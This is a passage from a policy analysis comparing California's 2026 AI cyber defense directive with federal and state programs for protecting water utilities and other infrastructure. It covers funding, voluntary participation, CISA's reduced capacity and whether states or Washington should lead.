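Money is less useful for replacing national threat intelligence, or information about who is attacking, how, and whom they might attack next. Much of its value comes from covering attacks in many places. If hackers tamper with a controller in Minnesota, federal agencies can warn utilities in the other 49 states. Cal-CSIC mostly learns about attacks in California, which avoided the damage in July. Relying on its own incident reports, it would probably have had little to warn anyone about until the hackers reached the state.

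Some intelligence also comes from abroad. Seven federal agencies produced the April warning about Iranian-affiliated hackers, including the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and has no state equivalent. The FBI has a representative at Cal-CSIC, so California should still receive some of this information, but the representative can only pass on what federal analysts produce. If CISA has fewer analysts, California will get less information from it, however good the state's own AI is.

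The federal government also has legal powers that a Governor's directive cannot create. An AI system could find an exposed controller in seconds but still be unable to identify which utility to call. CISA can subpoena the internet provider for that information. Cal-CSIC would have to ask the provider for it, persuade CISA to use its subpoena power, or get the Legislature to pass a law.

Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky propose a similar division of work in CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026). They call for stronger defenses at large utilities, hands-on help for smaller ones, and federal support for both. California is well placed to provide the hands-on help because its staff are closer to the utilities than anyone in Washington. It would do this better with federal warnings about where to look first.

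### Voluntary help for utilities

The directive offers utilities help but doesn't require them to accept it. Voluntary help tends to reach organizations that are already concerned about cybersecurity. Only nine of the 58 counties accepted Cal-CSIC's help with their election systems. Interest was also limited after the July attacks. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reported in November that a little over 100 water systems nationwide had contacted the Water Watch Center, a help center that opened in August.

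The Legislature could instead require utilities to meet a security standard. That would cover the utilities that ignore offers, but a tiny water system can't meet a standard just because it is required to. A state law could at least settle in advance the kind of legal objections that opponents raised against the EPA's requirements.

If California's public water systems asked for help at the same rate as the counties, Cal-CSIC would get about 1,100 requests, far more than its small staff could handle. Keeping the program voluntary protects the center from overload, but it means missing some of the weakest utilities. A reasonable compromise would be to require something simple from every utility, such as a yearly list of its controllers connected to the internet, and to keep the more labor-intensive help voluntary. Cal-CSIC would then know where the worst problems were before choosing whom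 to help.

Access to AI tools won't achieve much by itself either. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. For a team that small, a tool that finds flaws is useful only if it also fixes some of them or shows which ones matter most.

### Dependence on AI companies

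The program will probably rely on a few private AI companies that the state must also oversee. Anthropic, for example, supplies Cal OES with security tools and must send it safety reports under SB 53. Cal OES might hesitate to press a company whose products protect the agency's own code.

OpenAI's position is more awkward because a California county could end up defending its network with OpenAI's products while the state is suing the company. California sued on November 16, two months after the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, started a pilot program to give state and local defenders OpenAI's technology.

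California can't easily avoid these companies, because only a few make the strongest models, and defenders without those models would still face attackers using them. But the state can make depending on them less risky. Contracts can let a department switch suppliers and take its data with it, and departments can keep their own records of what an AI agent did instead of relying on the vendor's. The March order also gives the state leverage by asking for recommendations on barring contractors that courts have found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

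### Politics and "first-in-the-nation"

Newsom, a Democrat, announced the program three months before the midterm elections and five months before the end of his term. He had said in 2025 that he would consider running for president, and much of his office's announcement was about cuts by the Trump administration. The contrast with Trump may well have affected the announcement's date and wording.

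The July attacks on water systems probably had less influence on the directive's content, because the state's security office had set out most of the same work in June. Newsom has also used orders for other parts of AI policy. His September order on AI safety plans came two years after he vetoed tougher safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Orders are quicker than laws and leave him in control of the details, but they are easier to undo.

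The Governor's office called the program "first-in-the-nation" but did not explain what it was first to do. California may be the first state to put a named AI defense program inside a state cyber center with an officer in every agency. The claim is less convincing for the work itself, because other states already ran cyber centers, some with far more staff per resident than California's, and CDT was using AI to sort security alerts before the program existed. The administration uses the phrase often, including three times in the preamble to the September order. The program was the first to be announced, but it had published no plan by early December.

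### The next governor

California limits governors to two terms, so Newsom will leave office on January 4, 2027, which is 27 days after the plan is due. His directive doesn't automatically expire when he leaves. CDT's list of orders on information technology still includes some issued by his three predecessors, going back to 1999. But the next governor can rewrite the directive, withdraw it, or let it lapse by appointing people with other priorities.

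Cal-CSIC, its mission and the AI playbook rest on statutes that only the Legislature can change. The AI Cyber Defense Program, the officers and the promise of wider access don't appear to have statutory protection.

Cal-CSIC existed only under Jerry Brown's executive order until the Legislature wrote it into law a few months before he left office. Otherwise, Newsom could have closed it as soon as he became governor. The Legislature could also write the AI program into law, or the program could continue for a while with funding from the state budget.

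The next governor will have to make a first decision about that money almost immediately, because the state constitution requires a budget proposal by January 10. State finance officials do most of the work on that proposal in the fall, before a new governor takes office. A plan delivered on December 8 would reach them very late, so any staff or equipment it requested could realistically be added only in the revised budget in May.

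## Other state and federal programs for AI cyber defense, July to December 2026

California's next governor will have other programs to compare with Newsom's. In the second half of 2026, the White House set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and started a water security pilot in Texas. New York put more money into water security, and a nonprofit began testing OpenAI's technology with state and local governments. A bipartisan group in Congress proposed giving infrastructure operators free use of advanced AI.

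### Executive Order 14409 and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Much of the federal work goes back to an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten weeks before Newsom's directive. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives and guidance. Among other things, these were meant to help state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools. The tools could include the most capable AI models "where appropriate".

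California's promise of wider access to AI-enabled defenses therefore resembles one the federal government had already made. Neither Trump nor Newsom specified how many organizations would get the tools or who would pay. Trump's order was subject to the availability of appropriations, so it provided no money itself. He also told the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI vulnerability detection, but only for applicants developing it, so a water district that only wants to use such a tool might not qualify.

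The order also covers the strongest models before their release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out a licensing requirement. As with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a small utility would benefit mainly if the manufacturer of its controllers were a partner.

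The order also called for a clearinghouse, which the White House (2026) announced in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) described it as a formal way for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about flaws that AI finds. A senior official quoted by KRDO said it would keep companies from wasting effort on the same flaws and check that reported flaws are real. Engineers from industry and government would then rank the flaws and fix them.

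Suppose a bank and a power company use the same free program, and AI tools at both find the same flaw in it. Without coordination, the volunteer who maintains the program gets two reports, possibly with different severity ratings, and has to work out that they describe the same problem. A clearinghouse could check the flaw once, send the volunteer a single report with a proposed patch, and tell both companies when the patch is ready. This would reduce the load on maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

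The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* noted that nothing in the announcement suggests Gold Eagle can force a company to fix a flaw, and that the White House did not name the agency running it day to day. Officials also declined to name the participating companies. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking reports, but did not say how many flaws had been fixed as a result.

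The patch clearinghouse would probably have done little against the July water attacks either, because distributing patches doesn't change default passwords or disconnect cellular modems.

### The Texas water pilot

The administration's second project, Project Watershed 250, works directly with water utilities. Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, launched it in San Antonio on August 31 with Texas Governor Greg Abbott. CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* reports that companies are volunteering to carry out practice attacks on the utilities, harden the utilities' systems and supply AI tools. According to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026), Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, oversees the work, with the EPA and CISA as federal partners. GovTech's *Texas Cyber Command Joins Federal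 Water Sector Cybersecurity Pilot* adds that utilities pay nothing.

In *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, Texas Cyber Command promises participants "hands-on remediation support" as well as assessments. That is a good choice because a utility with no security staff may be unable to act on an assessment without help.

The 13 companies Axios lists can help only a fraction of Texas's water utilities in six months. The state has more than 7,400 public water systems, about as many as California, so each company would have to help about 570 of them, or roughly 22 a week, to reach them all. The pilot's main value would therefore be in what the rest of the country learns from it.

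Donated work makes it harder to learn what the program would cost elsewhere, which is one of the pilot's most important lessons. If a company sends two engineers to a pumping station for a week without charging, the utility gets real help, but officials in another state can't tell how much they would have to pay for it. The results may also look better than a wider program could achieve, because companies have reason to send their best people to a pilot that could lead to sales nationwide, and utilities that volunteer are likely to be more cooperative than those that don't respond to the state.

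Cybersecurity Dive reported that the pilot would last 60 days, but Cairncross said at the launch that it would last six months, which would take it to the end of February 2027. On that schedule, it is too early to expect final results.

Cairncross defended starting small at a conference on September 10. He said earlier administrations had announced solutions for all 50 states, and people had rolled their eyes and moved on. He also objected to giving utilities money and expecting them to manage the rest alone, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and said the program would move to other sectors soon. He is right that a utility without expertise could spend a grant badly, but the help he is offering also costs money, which the companies are paying for now.

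On September 29, Cairncross described a broader effort to put AI models to use across the infrastructure sectors. Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*, reports that Cairncross believed this effort was "functioning well", though his remarks include no figures. Cairncross also advised chief executives to find out which AI agents run on their systems and at their suppliers, who authorized them, and what they can access. California's June guide gives much the same advice. He added that the country needs incentives to replace aging equipment that manufacturers no longer support. Such incentives may matter more to water utilities than any AI model.

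### How this fits with a smaller CISA

Trump's June order gave CISA more work after about a third of its staff had left, and two months after the White House had asked Congress to shrink the agency. CISA had to issue the directives, help utilities get AI tools, advise on the clearinghouse and the grants, and help design the early access arrangement.

Before the order, Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA would normally help policymakers understand new threats but lacked "the bench strength" to do so. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, wanted the agency empowered to work with AI labs and infrastructure operators to find and fix the most serious flaws. Gold Eagle is fairly close to what she described, except that Trump put the Treasury in charge of forming it and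 made CISA one of several agencies to be consulted.

CISA then seemed to lose influence in the fall. Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the government's latest AI security project. A month later, experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). CISA may still be advising the group privately, and it is a partner in both Gold Eagle and the Texas pilot. But the White House's late November release, *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), fits awkwardly with a task force that has no visible role for the main civilian cyber agency.

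Judging by its officials' statements, the administration believes CISA doesn't have to do most of the cyber defense work. The White House said partners built Gold Eagle with the government's "existing authorities and resources". In Texas, companies supply the labor and a state agency supervises it. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the June order, presents protecting infrastructure and leading the world in AI as parts of the same policy. The order itself favors collaboration with industry over what it calls burdensome regulation.

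CISA is also trying to recover some capacity. In June it was preparing to expand hiring, but one of its senior infrastructure officials was leaving on loan to the White House cyber office, according to GovExec's *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (2026). The agency's acting head, Nick Andersen, told Cybersecurity Dive that a new framework for working with infrastructure operators would pay more attention to cybersecurity than the old one, from 2006. It would also allow working groups on subjects such as operational technology (OT). The Department of Homeland Security introduced its framework, ANCHOR-CI, in July. Bob Kolasky, former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop it was still unclear whether this would improve on the arrangements the administration had scrapped the year before.

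The administration's answer is reasonable for software flaws. AI companies and software makers have the models and most of the engineers, and coordinating them takes far fewer people than doing their work.

The administration's case for the cut is much weaker for utilities. The Texas pilot offers free practice attacks, but the White House's budget request would cut the number CISA performs for infrastructure operators nationwide by about 60%. If the companies stop volunteering in March 2027, a Texas utility that wants a second test could have to wait for a CISA team with much less money. The administration would have a better case if it had shown that companies will keep doing this work after the pilot, or that someone will pay them.

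### The AI Cyber Defense Act

On September 21, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act (H.R. 10519), which would create a pilot program at CISA to give infrastructure operators free access to the most advanced AI models. The bill would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026).

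Any owner or operator of critical infrastructure could apply, with priority for nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small organizations. For example, a small privately owned water company can't get the MS-ISAC membership that Cal OES pays for, but it could apply here and might get priority because of its size.

Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would buy the AI and provide technical help, so that operators could "securely utilize" it to find, test for and repair vulnerabilities. Central purchasing could be a useful safeguard. A water district has little power to negotiate over how an AI company uses maps of the district's network, while a department buying for hundreds of operators could insist on confidentiality and on records of everything an AI agent does. But "securely" leaves a lot for CISA to decide, such as whether an agent could change a pump's settings or only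 recommend a change to a human operator.

Gottheimer argued that many communities can't afford the "AI tokens" they need, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. Cost is an obstacle for a tiny utility, but the AI may be one of the cheaper parts of the job. In the British tests, GPT-6.2 Astra got through the whole Zero Energy network for a median of $168 in computing costs. Reviewing an AI system's findings, driving to a pumping station and replacing a controller can easily cost more. The technical help could be worth more to small operators than the free models, if CISA has enough people to provide it.

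Spread evenly over five years, the $100 million comes to $20 million a year nationwide. California's share by population would be about $2.3 million a year. The national figure of $20 million is less than a fifth of the $106.3 million that the White House wants to cut from CISA's regional operations, outside training and penetration tests in a single year. If Congress passed both the bill and those cuts, a utility might get an AI subscription but no longer have the adviser who could have helped install it.

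The bill's co-sponsors are Republicans Don Bacon of Nebraska and Zach Nunn of Iowa, and Democrats Hillary Scholten of Michigan and Greg Landsman of Ohio. Gottheimer is the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee's cyber subcommittee and one of three co-chairs of his party's House commission on AI. The bill does not appear to have advanced beyond its introduction by early December, and it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. If it passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

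### New York's grants and help for cities

New York responded to the water attacks by raising its grants for basic water security work from $2.5 million to $9 million. If a typical project cost $30,000, the original sum would pay for about 83 projects and the new one for 300. Even 300 projects won't cover every small utility in the state, but a firewall bought with a grant starts protecting a network as soon as someone installs it, and it addresses the weakness the July hackers used.

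As Cairncross pointed out, grants are hardest for the weakest utilities to use, because those utilities are the worst at knowing what to buy, filling in applications and managing the work. New York's grants would achieve more if the state also sent someone to help utilities choose equipment.

City governments can also get help from associations they already belong to, such as the National League of Cities, which has its own initiative. An association can spread advice quickly and negotiate for its members, but it can't order a city to fix anything. It is also less likely to reach water districts and private water companies, which are not cities.

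The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, announced its pilot with OpenAI on September 4. *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the pilot brings together state, local, tribal and territorial governments and infrastructure organizations. They will use OpenAI's technology to find and confirm vulnerabilities, prioritize them, and help fix them.

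Local governments are a sensible group for the center to test this on. In a 2024 survey, 80% of local respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Only 35% of local governments met the survey's benchmark for good security practice, compared with 46% of states. Tyler Scarlotta, who manages programs for the center's members, said a city or county office may have only one technology or security employee, who is busy with daily tasks.

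By early December, the center does not appear to have published how many serious flaws the participants fixed, how many hours that took, or how often the AI raised a false alarm. Those results would be useful for judging whether the AI helps that employee.

### How the programs compare

| Program | Who pays, and how much | Who gets help | Anything compulsory? | Delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
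| California's AI Cyber Defense Program | State; no sum announced | State agencies, local governments, infrastructure operators | State agencies must designate an officer | No public plan or named officers |
| Gold Eagle | Federal agencies, from existing resources; companies contribute | Federal agencies, software makers, infrastructure companies | No | Receiving and ranking flaw reports since July |
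| Project Watershed 250 | Companies donate services; no significant budget | Texas water and wastewater utilities | No | Launched August 31; six-month pilot still due to be running |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Federal government; $100 million over 2027–2031 if Congress appropriates it | Infrastructure operators, with priority for small, rural, public and nonprofit ones | No | Nothing yet; only a bill |
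| New York's water grants | State; $9 million, up from $2.5 million | Water utilities | No | Larger grant fund |
| Center for Internet Security pilot | Center and OpenAI; no sum announced | State, local, tribal and territorial governments, infrastructure organizations | No | Launched September 4; no results reported |

California's program covers more kinds of organizations than New York's or Texas's, and unlike the others it places a duty on state agencies. But New York has committed a specific sum, and Texas has named the companies that will do the work. California had announced neither by early December.

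All six programs are voluntary for utilities, so they could all end up helping the same well-organized ones while thousands of others never apply.

### Whether states or the federal government should lead

Supporters of national leadership point out that attackers operate across state lines. When one campaign reaches a dozen states, as July's did, a national agency can warn the utilities that haven't been attacked yet.

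There is also an economic reason to pay for that work nationally. If Minnesota spends money to detect a new attack, its warning also protects utilities in California, which doesn't share the cost. Each state therefore has a reason to spend less than the warnings are worth to the country and to hope another state will pay.

AI strengthens the case for a national approach in some ways. A few companies make the strongest models, and a flaw in a widely used controller affects utilities everywhere, so it would be wasteful for 50 states to negotiate separately for the same models and report the same flaw to the same manufacturer. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) includes a related argument from Jessica Maksimov, co-author of a report by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation. She wants CISA to lead the protection of AI companies and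 data centers because it already works across sectors and departments. Her reasoning about the AI industry also applies to the water and power companies that use its products.

National leadership also depends on Congress, which has not been reliable. A 2015 law sets the rules for companies to voluntarily share information about cyber threats. Michaels, Egan and Daniel wrote in *America's AI cyber defense gap needs Congress to act* that Congress had let the law's authorization lapse twice in five months and then passed only short extensions. A utility's lawyers may advise against sharing information if the rules could expire in a few weeks. It is also unclear which federal agency would lead. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that naming a federal lead for AI security would start a bureaucratic turf war.

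Since early in his second term, Trump has favored giving states more responsibility, which also saves the federal government money. *President Trump Issues Executive Order Calling on State and Local Governments* (Rubin, 2025) describes a March 2025 order that encouraged states and localities to invest in preparing for cyberattacks and other hazards. In *Message on Critical Infrastructure* (November 2025), Trump wrote of "empowering States and municipalities" to make good choices about infrastructure.

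The best argument for state leadership is that state drinking water officials already deal with these utilities over water quality, so they know which ones are short of staff and which managers will respond. The July attacks support this view. Federal agencies had published the right advice in April, but many utilities had no one to make sure they followed it.

The claim that states can act sooner has less support so far. Newsom announced his program two weeks after the Minnesota attacks, but almost four months later the state had not published a plan. About six weeks after Trump ordered Gold Eagle, it was receiving reports. Texas launched its pilot five weeks after the attacks, but it worked with the White House and with companies that had offered their services for free.

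States also differ widely in what they can do, as Cal OES's comparison of cyber center staffing showed. Abbott said at the Texas launch that many rural water providers "simply don't have the resources they need". If states have to lead without federal money, a utility's protection will depend heavily on its state, and attackers can choose targets in the states that do least.

The two sides disagree less about how to divide the work than they appear to. The White House calls for state leadership but started the Texas pilot itself, and Gottheimer's federal program would still leave each operator to apply and make the repairs. They disagree more about money. Cybersecurity Dive reports that experts agree water utilities have no chance of defending themselves without federal support, but disagree about what form it should take. The most workable arrangement is probably for the federal government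 to handle threat warnings, software flaws and access to the strongest models, and to help pay for state staff who visit the utilities. None of the federal programs started in 2026 helps pay for such staff.
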